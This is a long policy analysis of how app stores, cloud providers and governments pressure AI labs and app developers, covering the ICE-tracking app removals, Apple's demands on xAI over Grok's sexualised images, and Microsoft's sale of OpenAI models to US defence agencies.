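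*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard the requirement is to meet. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Despite thousands of pages of messages between officials and the companies, some of them angry, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that no plaintiff had standing for an injunction. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform to suppress a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had begun moderating such posts before many of the contacts with officials, and had their own commercial reasons for doing so.

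This reasoning makes sense as an account of cause, since a company that would have acted anyway was not coerced. But it makes coercion hard to prove. The best evidence of why the platform acted is in its own emails and the government's. A plaintiff can usually demand those only after surviving an early motion to dismiss, which a judge may grant because the plaintiff has too little evidence of cause. The platform could supply the evidence, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the officials and avoid the embarrassment of admitting that it gave in. Apple also had little money at stake in defending ICEBlock, a free app that earned it no commission.

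### The 2026 rulings

Mark Hodges of Indiana, who created the app Eyes Up, sued in February 2026 with Kassandra Rosado. Meta had taken down her Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal court in Chicago found that they had standing and that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. He wrote that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and cited "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, according to The Washington Times (2026). He issued an injunction barring the government from pressuring Apple or Facebook over the plaintiffs' material.

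The sequence of events helped the plaintiffs. In *Murthy*, the platforms had already been removing similar posts when officials intervened. Apple, by contrast, had carried Eyes Up since August 2025 and removed it around the time of a demand that the attorney general then announced. If an official makes the same demand but never discloses it, the developer is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, so the law is much better at catching officials who publicize their demands than those who keep them private.

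In November 2026, more than a year after Apple removed Eyes Up, the government settled the case and agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The government must also tell Apple and Meta about the ruling. Neither company was a defendant, so the court could not order Apple to restore the app, and Apple had already rejected Hodges's appeal. Focal News reported that Eyes Up was still available from its website and Google Play.

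Aaron's case has moved more slowly. He filed it in Washington, D.C., on 8 December 2025, and the government has asked Judge Dabney Friedrich to dismiss it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* summarises the arguments. The government contends that Aaron has not separated officials' criticism from Apple's own reasons for moderating its store, which is essentially the argument that succeeded in *Murthy*. Aaron answers that Bondi publicly described the removal as compliance with her demand. He also says the threats of prosecution led him to abandon an Android version, change his travel plans and switch to encrypted communications. His lawyers sent the judge further rulings in August 2026, but the docket showed no decision on the motion as of 16 November.

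Aaron says he abandoned the Android version because officials threatened him directly. On that account, this harm was separate from Apple's removals and would have happened even if Apple had refused to remove anything.

### Hong Kong and Russia

Requests like Bondi's are more common outside the United States. Apple's transparency report for 2022, the first to give annual figures for the whole App Store, counted 1,474 apps removed because of government demands. China accounted for 1,435 of them, mostly games without a Chinese licence. Apple removed about 186,000 apps in total that year, so government demands caused less than 1% of removals. Google's reports count government requests across its services, including YouTube and Google Play, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

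Such counts also depend on what a company treats as a demand. According to Raskin, Apple removed the ICE apps before it received any formal request. A report limited to formal demands would omit removals that followed a phone call and apps that developers never submitted for fear of rejection. The figures also give a routine licensing matter the same weight as the removal of a political app during a crisis.

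HKmap.live, one of the political apps, let users report the positions of police and protesters on a shared map during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Apple rejected the app, then approved it, then removed it within days, after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, attacked the company for carrying it. Apple said a Hong Kong police unit had confirmed that people were using the app to ambush officers and to commit crimes where there were no police. The developers said there was no evidence for this. Apple gave almost the same reason for removing ICEBlock six years later, and it didn't cite a court order in either case.

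After the removal, iPhone users could still use HKmap.live through its website, which they could save to their home screens. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version. Tsai pointed out that its removal would therefore eventually end the service, because even people who already had the app could not move it to a new phone.

In Russia, an app built by allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended the candidate in each district most likely to defeat the ruling party's. A court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist in June 2021, and the authorities demanded that Apple and Google remove the app. Both companies removed it on 17 September, the first day of voting in the parliamentary election.

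*The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under another name, and the agents found her there. Apple's representative in Moscow reportedly went through something similar. If these reports are right, the companies' share of the Russian market had little to do with the decision to remove the app. Even a company willing to lose all its Russian sales would still have had employees to protect. A lab or cloud company with staff in a country is exposed to this kind of pressure even if it has many other ways to reach customers.

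### The TikTok law

Congress can avoid the uncertainty of jawboning by passing a law that specifies what platforms must do. In April 2024, it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave the Chinese company ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell by then, it would become illegal for app stores to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States, or for hosting companies to provide computing services that let others do so.

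The penalties fall on the stores and hosts. The maximum is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation:

Maximum penalty = $5,000 × number of such users

If 20 million people updated TikTok through one store, that store could owe up to $100 billion, more than Apple's entire profit of about $94 billion in its 2024 financial year. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum across all the companies involved was $850 billion. A court could set a much lower figure, but few companies would take that risk for another company's app.

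The TikTok law was much closer to the kind of duty Heim and colleagues wanted for cloud companies than the ICEBlock demand was. Apple and Google could read the law months in advance, and TikTok could challenge it before it took effect. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down its American service late the next day, and both stores removed the app.

President-elect Trump then promised not to penalise the companies, and TikTok resumed service on 19 January. Its hosting companies relied on that promise, but Apple and Google waited until Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. They restored the app to their stores on 13 February. Until then, existing users could open TikTok, but nobody could install it from either store. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025, although the act allowed only one extension of up to 90 days,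 and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

Enforcement of a clear statute had thus come to depend on officials' discretion. For most of 2025, Apple and Google carried an app that the law required them to drop. Their main protection from enormous penalties was letters from the attorney general, which might not have bound a later administration. In October of that year, the same attorney general asked Apple to remove ICEBlock. No public evidence shows that anyone at Apple connected the two matters, but losing her goodwill was a far greater risk to Apple than losing a free app.

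### What carries over to an AI lab's app

An AI lab is much less exposed to the stores than Aaron was, because people can also reach its models through a cloud platform or, as with HKmap.live, a browser. After a removal, the lab would still lose new subscribers who look for apps only in the store, and its phone users would gradually lose features, such as voice conversation, that work best in an installed app. This would be a serious nuisance but probably not a chokepoint for a lab that earns most of its money from businesses, while a lab with mainly consumer subscribers has more to lose.

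Being available in a browser offers an app little protection against a law like the TikTok act, which covers hosting companies as well as app stores. When TikTok shut down in January 2025, its website stopped working too. The act would not reach an American lab, because apart from ByteDance's own apps it applies only to apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A president could use it against a Chinese company's chatbot only if the chatbot met the act's other conditions, such as letting users share content with each other. But Congress could pass a similar law that covered American labs, and penalties of $5,000 per user would give a cloud company a strong reason to drop a lab, however much the lab paid it.

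A lab would also have trouble proving that informal pressure caused a removal. It could afford better lawyers than Aaron or Hodges, but it would still have to show why the store removed the app, probably without an attorney general's televised account as evidence. It would also have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. That was easy for apps that carried people's reports and videos of public officials, but it would be harder in a dispute over which customers may use a model or what safeguards it must have.

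The stores gave the developers of the ICE apps no terms to negotiate. Apple did not offer to readmit ICEBlock if Aaron delayed its alerts or blurred its locations, so the removal did not press him to make any particular change. Apple did offer terms to Parler, and it would have more reason to offer them to a large lab than to the ICE apps' developers, because the lab's subscriptions earn the stores commissions and many phone owners want its app. Such an offer would put the lab's safety policy under pressure.

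## Pressure on the app stores over Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, Apple privately threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its app store unless Grok's developer, xAI, strengthened its safeguards. Grok, made by the Elon Musk company that also owned the social network X, was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Unlike the developers of the ICE apps, xAI got the chance to make changes and stay in the store.

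### How many images Grok made

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone can reply to a photo there and ask Grok to alter it, and the altered picture appears in the same thread. People who wanted such images previously had to find a tool, upload a photo and post the result somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) pointed out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok turned these steps into a single public act.

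X's users got the feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

These counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify each image as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

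The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 across the full set. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

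Neither estimate measured consent, so both may include invented people and users who asked for edits of themselves. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition when they studied X between 19 February and 27 March, after xAI had tightened its rules. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations examined. In 57 of them, users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

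The fall from 65% to 3% overstates the improvement, because the two studies counted different things. But the later study does show that the problem continued, and that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so even suspending repeat offenders would have helped.

### The senators' letter and Apple's warning

On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had dealt with the violations. They wanted the apps removed at least temporarily during a full investigation, and asked for a reply by 23 January (PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*). The senators contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed the ICE apps. They also warned that inaction would undermine the companies' argument in court that their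 stores are safer than direct downloads (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). On 14 January, 28 campaign groups made a similar demand of Google in a letter published by UltraViolet (*Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations*, 2026).

X and Grok stayed in both app stores, and Apple said little in public. It answered the senators on 30 January, but the letter's contents became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. Apple told the senators that it had found both apps in breach of its guidelines and had required plans for better moderation. It rejected a first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected Grok's next version and warned that it could remove the app. After more changes, it approved a later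 version as "substantially improved" (9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*).

No reply from Google appears to have become public, so the evidence that a store influenced xAI concerns Apple alone.

### What made xAI change its rules

Governments were pressing xAI directly at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | xAI's restrictions | Governments | Stores and their critics |
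|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 January | | The EU and regulators in Britain, India and Malaysia raise concerns; French ministers report X to prosecutors | |
| 8–9 January | On X, only paying users can make or edit images | | Senators ask the stores to remove both apps |
| 10–12 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | On X, nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing; new blocks apply where such images are illegal | | Campaign groups ask Google to remove both apps |
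| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| By 30 January | Further changes to the Grok app | | Apple approves Grok after rejecting earlier versions |

Apple's letter, as reported, doesn't date its contacts with xAI, so it is hard to tell what caused the first two restrictions. The limit to paying users was in place by the time the senators sent their letter, and The Record reported Wyden's complaint that it merely made people "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images". Several governments had contacted xAI by then, and Apple may have too.

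Governments are a more likely cause than Apple of at least part of the 14 January restrictions. Two countries had just blocked Grok, and Ofcom's investigation could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* suggested that Apple's demands explained the January changes, including the restrictions that applied only in particular countries. But Apple's content rules don't depend on whether an image is illegal where the user lives, while a company trying to satisfy national regulators has an obvious reason to block images only where they are illegal.

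The case for Apple's influence is stronger with the Grok app. The 14 January restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, and Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still made sexual images. Apple was holding up the app's updates and demanding changes, and was satisfied by 30 January. Evidence that the app became stricter while the website stayed the same would point strongly to Apple, which has no control over the website. Without that comparison, the main evidence is the account Apple gave to senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

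Apple probably got xAI to improve the app, but the order of events does not support the broader claim that the stores, rather than the regulators, made xAI change course. Governments had their own bargaining power, and some lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

### What the stores require of AI apps

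Apple's *App Review Guidelines* in force in April 2026 had no separate safety rule for AI-generated images, but Apple could rely on its bans on pornography and on content that is offensive or "just plain creepy". Apps with user-generated content also had to filter objectionable material, let people report it, and be able to block abusive users. Apple left itself plenty of discretion, telling developers that it would reject anything "over the line" and that they would know the line when they crossed it.

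Google has had a policy on AI-generated content since early 2024. It requires developers to prevent their apps from generating material that Google Play prohibits, including sexual deepfakes, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

Apple reviews each app and update before release, and developers must describe new features and give reviewers a working account. This suits software that behaves the same way after approval, but a chatbot's answers depend on a model on the lab's servers, and the lab can change that model at any time without submitting an update. A reviewer can test some prompts, but the results show only how the chatbot behaves that day. After that, Apple depends largely on complaints, journalists and the lab's good faith.

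Some developers of "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into nude images, exploit this weakness. *Wired* found a network of more than 400 apps and web domains, many posing as language tutors or workout coaches. When someone installed one of the apps, a server controlled whether they saw the innocent version or the explicit one. AppleInsider reported in *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) that Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. Tsai argued in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) that Apple's review process cannot stop this kind of deception.

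Apple has since made its rules more explicit. In June 2026, it added that it could remove apps without a plan for addressing content violations until they improved, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). It had treated Grok in much the same way. In October, it required apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, and threatened to expel developers who hid such features from reviewers (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Tsai objected that Apple's rules already banned these apps and that the real problem was enforcement.

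For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google. They searched for terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the leading results on AI-generated pictures of women. The accounts could get 135 apps capable of undressing people or putting them into sexual images or videos. Parental controls made little difference, because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them.

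The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Both figures overstate the demand for nudifying, since many people presumably wanted an ordinary photo or video editor. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue, when the stores would have received only a share of it.

Enforcement has tended to follow outside pressure. Apple announced its October rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several of them (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

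### Can a gatekeeper make a lab safer?

Apple's treatment of Grok is good evidence that a store can get a careless lab to add safeguards. Musk had helped popularise the feature, and xAI's first response on X was to put it behind a paywall. Apple rejected changes it considered inadequate and kept asking for more. It got results while Ofcom and the European Commission were still investigating, and before Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images in November. Speed matters because a court judgment a year later cannot undo the humiliation of someone whose picture has already spread.

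But Apple's standard was low, or at least unclear. It told the senators that X had "substantially resolved" its violations, yet Fontana and colleagues found new cases on X throughout the following weeks. In April, NBC News documented dozens of recent sexualised images that Grok had made without people's consent, though far fewer were appearing than in January. Apple did not publish a measure of success, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for too little or xAI failed to do what it had agreed to.

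Apple also had its own reasons to avoid a fight with Musk. In August 2025, he had accused it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store and threatened legal action (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*), and xAI sued later that month. Removing Grok would have given him another grievance to sue over and cost Apple its commission on any subscriptions bought in the app. There is no proof that either reason affected Apple's decision.

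The difference from ICEBlock is still hard to defend. Apple removed that app on the day the attorney general demanded it, but when three opposition senators, who had no power to prosecute, pressed it over X and Grok, it only negotiated privately with xAI. Apple could reasonably say that X and Grok have many lawful uses and that removing them would have punished millions of blameless users. That justifies giving xAI time to improve, but ICEBlock also had lawful uses and got no such time.

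### Should the direction of the pressure matter?

A principle that platforms may press labs to be safer but never less safe would be too simple, because people disagree about what counts as safety. Apple also cited safety when it removed ICEBlock. A stricter rule against sexual material can also do harm, for instance if it stops a chatbot from answering a teenager's question about contraception. In that case, a platform would help users by asking the lab to relax the rule.

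A better argument for treating the two directions differently is that a store that demands a safeguard sets a minimum, which the lab is free to exceed. A lab that sells through several stores can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest minimum. A platform that demands the removal of a safeguard sets a maximum, which may conflict with another platform's minimum and may force the lab to take part in something it thinks is wrong. The drawback of minimums is that the most restrictive store can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who use the lab's website.

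That drawback is easiest to accept when the safeguard protects people who never chose to use the product. If a stranger uses a chatbot to alter a woman's photo, she cannot protect herself by switching to another chatbot. A store therefore has good reason to demand safeguards against such images, even if it is also protecting its reputation.

Apple could try to defend the ICEBlock removal in the same way, since immigration agents had not agreed to appear on the app's map, but the evidence of harm was weaker. Each non-consensual image was itself an injury, and millions of sexualised images were public. ICEBlock could contribute to an injury only if someone used it to attack an agent, and its main function was to share lawful observations of public officials. Applying a principle based on harm to others therefore requires someone to judge the evidence, and in both cases Apple made that judgement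 privately, under rules broad enough to support almost any decision.

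## OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft's Azure

Apple could demand safeguards from xAI because xAI wanted to stay in the App Store. Microsoft had less need to demand anything from OpenAI, because its licence to OpenAI's models let it sell them under its own rules. From June 2023, Microsoft offered the models to US government agencies on its Azure cloud, while OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses. When reporters asked whose rules applied, Microsoft said its own did, and OpenAI referred them to Microsoft.

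### Military access while the ban stood

An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center planned to experiment with the models as soon as Microsoft offered them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). Microsoft suggested that agencies use the models to answer research questions, write code and summarise field reports.

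Microsoft soon promoted uses closer to combat. On 17 October 2023, its employee Nehemiah Kuhns gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. A slide proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems", the software that helps commanders follow a battle and coordinate strikes. The journalist Jack Poulson, who found the presentation on a contractor's public website, reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that the same slide recommended OpenAI's models for analysing surveillance images and video.

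In The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch, had sold nothing to the Defense Department, and had no evidence that anyone had used its models this way. Microsoft added that its usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract.

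Even Microsoft's rules were looser for government customers. Kuhns had said on a podcast in September 2023 that Azure's safeguards could interfere with federal agencies' work, so Microsoft had "agreed to enable an opt-out capability". Poulson asked OpenAI whether the opt-out let the military get around its ban. OpenAI replied that it did not offer opt-outs from its own policies and referred him to Microsoft for questions about Microsoft's policies. Microsoft would not say whether its military sales broke OpenAI's ban.

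*Wired* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure service in 2023. According to Gizmodo's summary, Microsoft confirmed to *Wired* that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms.

It is well established that defence bodies had access to the models and that one of them planned experiments. The evidence that they carried out experiments is somewhat weaker, and nothing public shows that they used the models in fighting before OpenAI dropped its ban. OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of such use is not very reassuring, because it probably had little means of knowing what they did. Microsoft ran the models on its own computers and told government customers that their data would stay within the Azure service.

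### OpenAI rewrites its policy

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on military use. The old policy had forbidden "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

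An OpenAI spokesman first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it hoped to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the new wording would give the company "the ability to have these discussions".

The 2023 experiments might not have broken the old policy even if it had applied to Azure's customers. The policy listed military use as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and summarising research papers carries little such risk. But in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker remembers the old rule as a complete ban on military use. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on these policies.

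The rewrite brought OpenAI's rules closer to what Microsoft had been selling for seven months, but no public evidence shows that Microsoft asked for the change. OpenAI had its own reasons, since it wanted to work with DARPA, and in June 2024 it appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board. A plausible guess is that Microsoft's sales may have made the ban easier to abandon, because the ban was already failing to keep the models away from the military. OpenAI might well have made the same change without those sales.

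Shoker argues that AI companies keep their military policies vague and change them often to leave their leaders free to choose. If she is right, outsiders will struggle to detect a platform's influence on such a policy, because they cannot tell exactly what the policy allowed before or after the platform applied pressure.

### Why OpenAI's policy did not bind Azure's customers

A business that bought access directly from OpenAI agreed to OpenAI's usage policy as part of the contract, but an agency that bought the same model from Azure signed a contract with Microsoft.

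Microsoft could offer that contract because it had a licence to OpenAI's models. It ran the models in its own data centres, sold access as the Azure OpenAI Service, and set the terms for customers. An agency that followed those terms could use a model in a way OpenAI's policy prohibited without breaking any promise the agency had made.

OpenAI could have closed this gap with a flow-down clause in the licence, requiring Microsoft to include OpenAI's policy in its contracts with customers. Microsoft's statement that its own policies would apply suggests that it recognised no such duty, and OpenAI did not mention one when reporters asked. If the licence limited Microsoft in other ways, OpenAI could have complained to Microsoft, but it would still have had no contract to enforce against the agency.

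There is a reasonable case for letting Microsoft set the terms. Microsoft had decades of experience as a defence contractor and could meet security requirements that a young AI company could not. By April 2025, the Azure OpenAI Service was authorised for US government work at every classification level, according to Microsoft (2025). Even if a lab set its own rules, it would struggle to check whether an agency was following them without staff cleared to see secret work.

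But this arrangement made OpenAI's public policy misleading. Someone who read it in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that the US military could not use GPT-4, even though a defence office was preparing to use it. OpenAI could have told readers, without compromising the military's security, that its policy did not cover sales by Microsoft.

Poulson argued that the arrangement gave OpenAI money, brand recognition and plausible deniability. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of revenue until April 2026, so OpenAI probably earned something from Azure's defence sales. OpenAI may therefore not have minded its loss of control much. There is no public evidence that OpenAI objected, and without such evidence one cannot show that Microsoft overrode its wishes.

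The Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as it had just before the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025).

### What exclusivity added

Microsoft's licence was also exclusive, so Azure was the only big cloud that could sell access to OpenAI's main models. This gave Microsoft an advantage with the military. In a September 2024 document, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, justified buying less than $15 million of Azure services without considering other suppliers. It listed "OpenAI tools" among the "unique features" that made Microsoft the only provider able to meet its needs. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and again referred questions to Microsoft, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed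 OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024).

By then OpenAI permitted some military work, so this purchase did not obviously conflict with its policy. But it shows how exclusivity limited both the customer's options and the lab's. An agency that wanted OpenAI's models with Azure's security clearances could not buy them through Amazon instead, and OpenAI could not offer the agency a contract there with stricter rules.

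The two companies loosened these terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, but products sold through its programming interface (API) remained exclusive to Azure (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025). The only exception was that OpenAI could provide API access to US national security customers on any cloud.

That exception allowed OpenAI to sign its own contracts with defence and intelligence agencies without making them use Azure, so OpenAI could write its usage policy into those contracts. But agencies could also stay on Azure and keep buying under Microsoft's terms.

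OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. This let OpenAI rent computers from other companies more freely.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Azure's exclusive right to OpenAI's API would last only until OpenAI achieved AGI, according to TelecomTalk, and OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once AGI was verified.

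This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. The October agreement therefore required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) noted that the definition of AGI was still contested and that the companies had not named the panel's members. Even a verified declaration would not have ended Microsoft's access, because its rights to OpenAI's models ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

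The clause could also have affected safety. A lab should be able to judge how capable its model is without worrying about the effect on its cloud contract. If announcing AGI would free OpenAI from large payments, outsiders would have reason to doubt the announcement, and they might also doubt any accompanying warning about the model's dangers. The panel reduced this problem, but both companies still had a financial stake in its verdict. There is no public evidence that the clause changed any of OpenAI's safety decisions.

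### Amazon's $50 billion and the end of exclusivity

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell a new service built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also committed to using about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips and added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement for computing power (OpenAI, 2026).

Microsoft had the exclusive right to host "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, in which the model keeps nothing for next time. The insurer's software makes such a request when it sends a letter and gets back a summary. Amazon and OpenAI therefore planned their new service on Bedrock to be "stateful", so that AI agents would remember earlier work and use a company's other software. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents.

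The same day, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that nothing in their relationship had changed. It said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, that any stateless request arising from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft from its partnerships with other clouds. The statement also said that Frontier would continue to run on Azure, which was awkward to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement that Amazon's chips would help meet demand for Frontier.

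Amazon also gained some bargaining power. It paid $15 billion at first and promised the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. GeekWire found in securities filings that Amazon's obligation to pay the $35 billion would end if the companies' collaboration agreement ended. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to avoid a serious dispute with Amazon until the money arrived. By the end of July, Amazon had completed the investment and held a stake of about 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. No public evidence suggests that Amazon used the conditions to ask for a change in OpenAI's safety policy.

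Microsoft's exclusivity ended two months later, on 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's API on other clouds | For US national security customers only | For all customers |
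| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. AGI now matters much less to the contract, because Microsoft has already given up the exclusive right that AGI could have ended, and payments no longer depend on AGI.

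Amazon announced the next day that it would offer OpenAI's models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). In October, OpenAI announced that it would also sell through Google Cloud, where customers could pay with money they had already committed to Google. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) described this as a private preview, and Google planned a general release within weeks. By November, OpenAI was also selling through Oracle's marketplace, according to *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026).

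Outsiders cannot tell how much these sellers have reduced OpenAI's dependence on Azure. OpenAI (2026) said in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, but they started from zero, so their growth rate is a poor measure of how much business they do there. As of October, neither OpenAI nor Amazon had said how much extra business their deal had produced (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*).

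### Whose rules apply on each cloud

Each cloud's sales terms determine whether customers are bound by a lab's usage policy, and those terms may differ between two labs on the same marketplace. A lab therefore does not bring customers under its policy just by selling through more clouds.

A customer who buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry accepts Anthropic's usage policy, but Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models there under its own licence and terms. A company could therefore buy both models on one bill and owe duties to Anthropic but not to OpenAI.

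A cloud company can also be the seller of a model and still require customers to follow the lab's rules, as AWS does with OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock. Microsoft and OpenAI could have agreed to apply OpenAI's rules to Azure's government customers in the same way.

Google Cloud customers will buy OpenAI's models through Google's marketplace. OpenAI promoted the arrangement by emphasising Google's access controls and data governance. These help a bank, for example, control which employees can see its customers' records, but they do not determine whether the bank may use the model for something OpenAI forbids. OpenAI's policy binds the bank only if OpenAI is the seller or Google includes the policy in its terms.

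A lab can also limit who gets a model. In December 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock only to eligible customers, through a programme called Daybreak Red. This suggests that a lab can keep restrictions on a sensitive model when another company distributes it. How well those restrictions work depends on who checks eligibility and who monitors approved customers.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it received

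OpenAI's clearest loss was control over who could use its models through Azure and for what. In 2023, Microsoft, its largest distributor, acted contrary to OpenAI's policy on the military. Until October 2025, OpenAI also could not offer its API to national security agencies on a rival cloud. Its agreement with Microsoft that month allowed it to publish the weights only of models that met "requisite capability criteria", so OpenAI had to settle part of its release policy with a cloud company. Microsoft may have wanted that limit for commercial reasons, since anyone can run a published model without paying for Azure, but the companies did not explain it.

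In return, OpenAI received money and computing power on a scale that few others could offer. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2024. In March 2026, OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft still provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to a CNBC report carried by Newsfilter. OpenAI listed this dependence as a business risk, although a spokesperson called the warning standard legal language, Claw Times reported.

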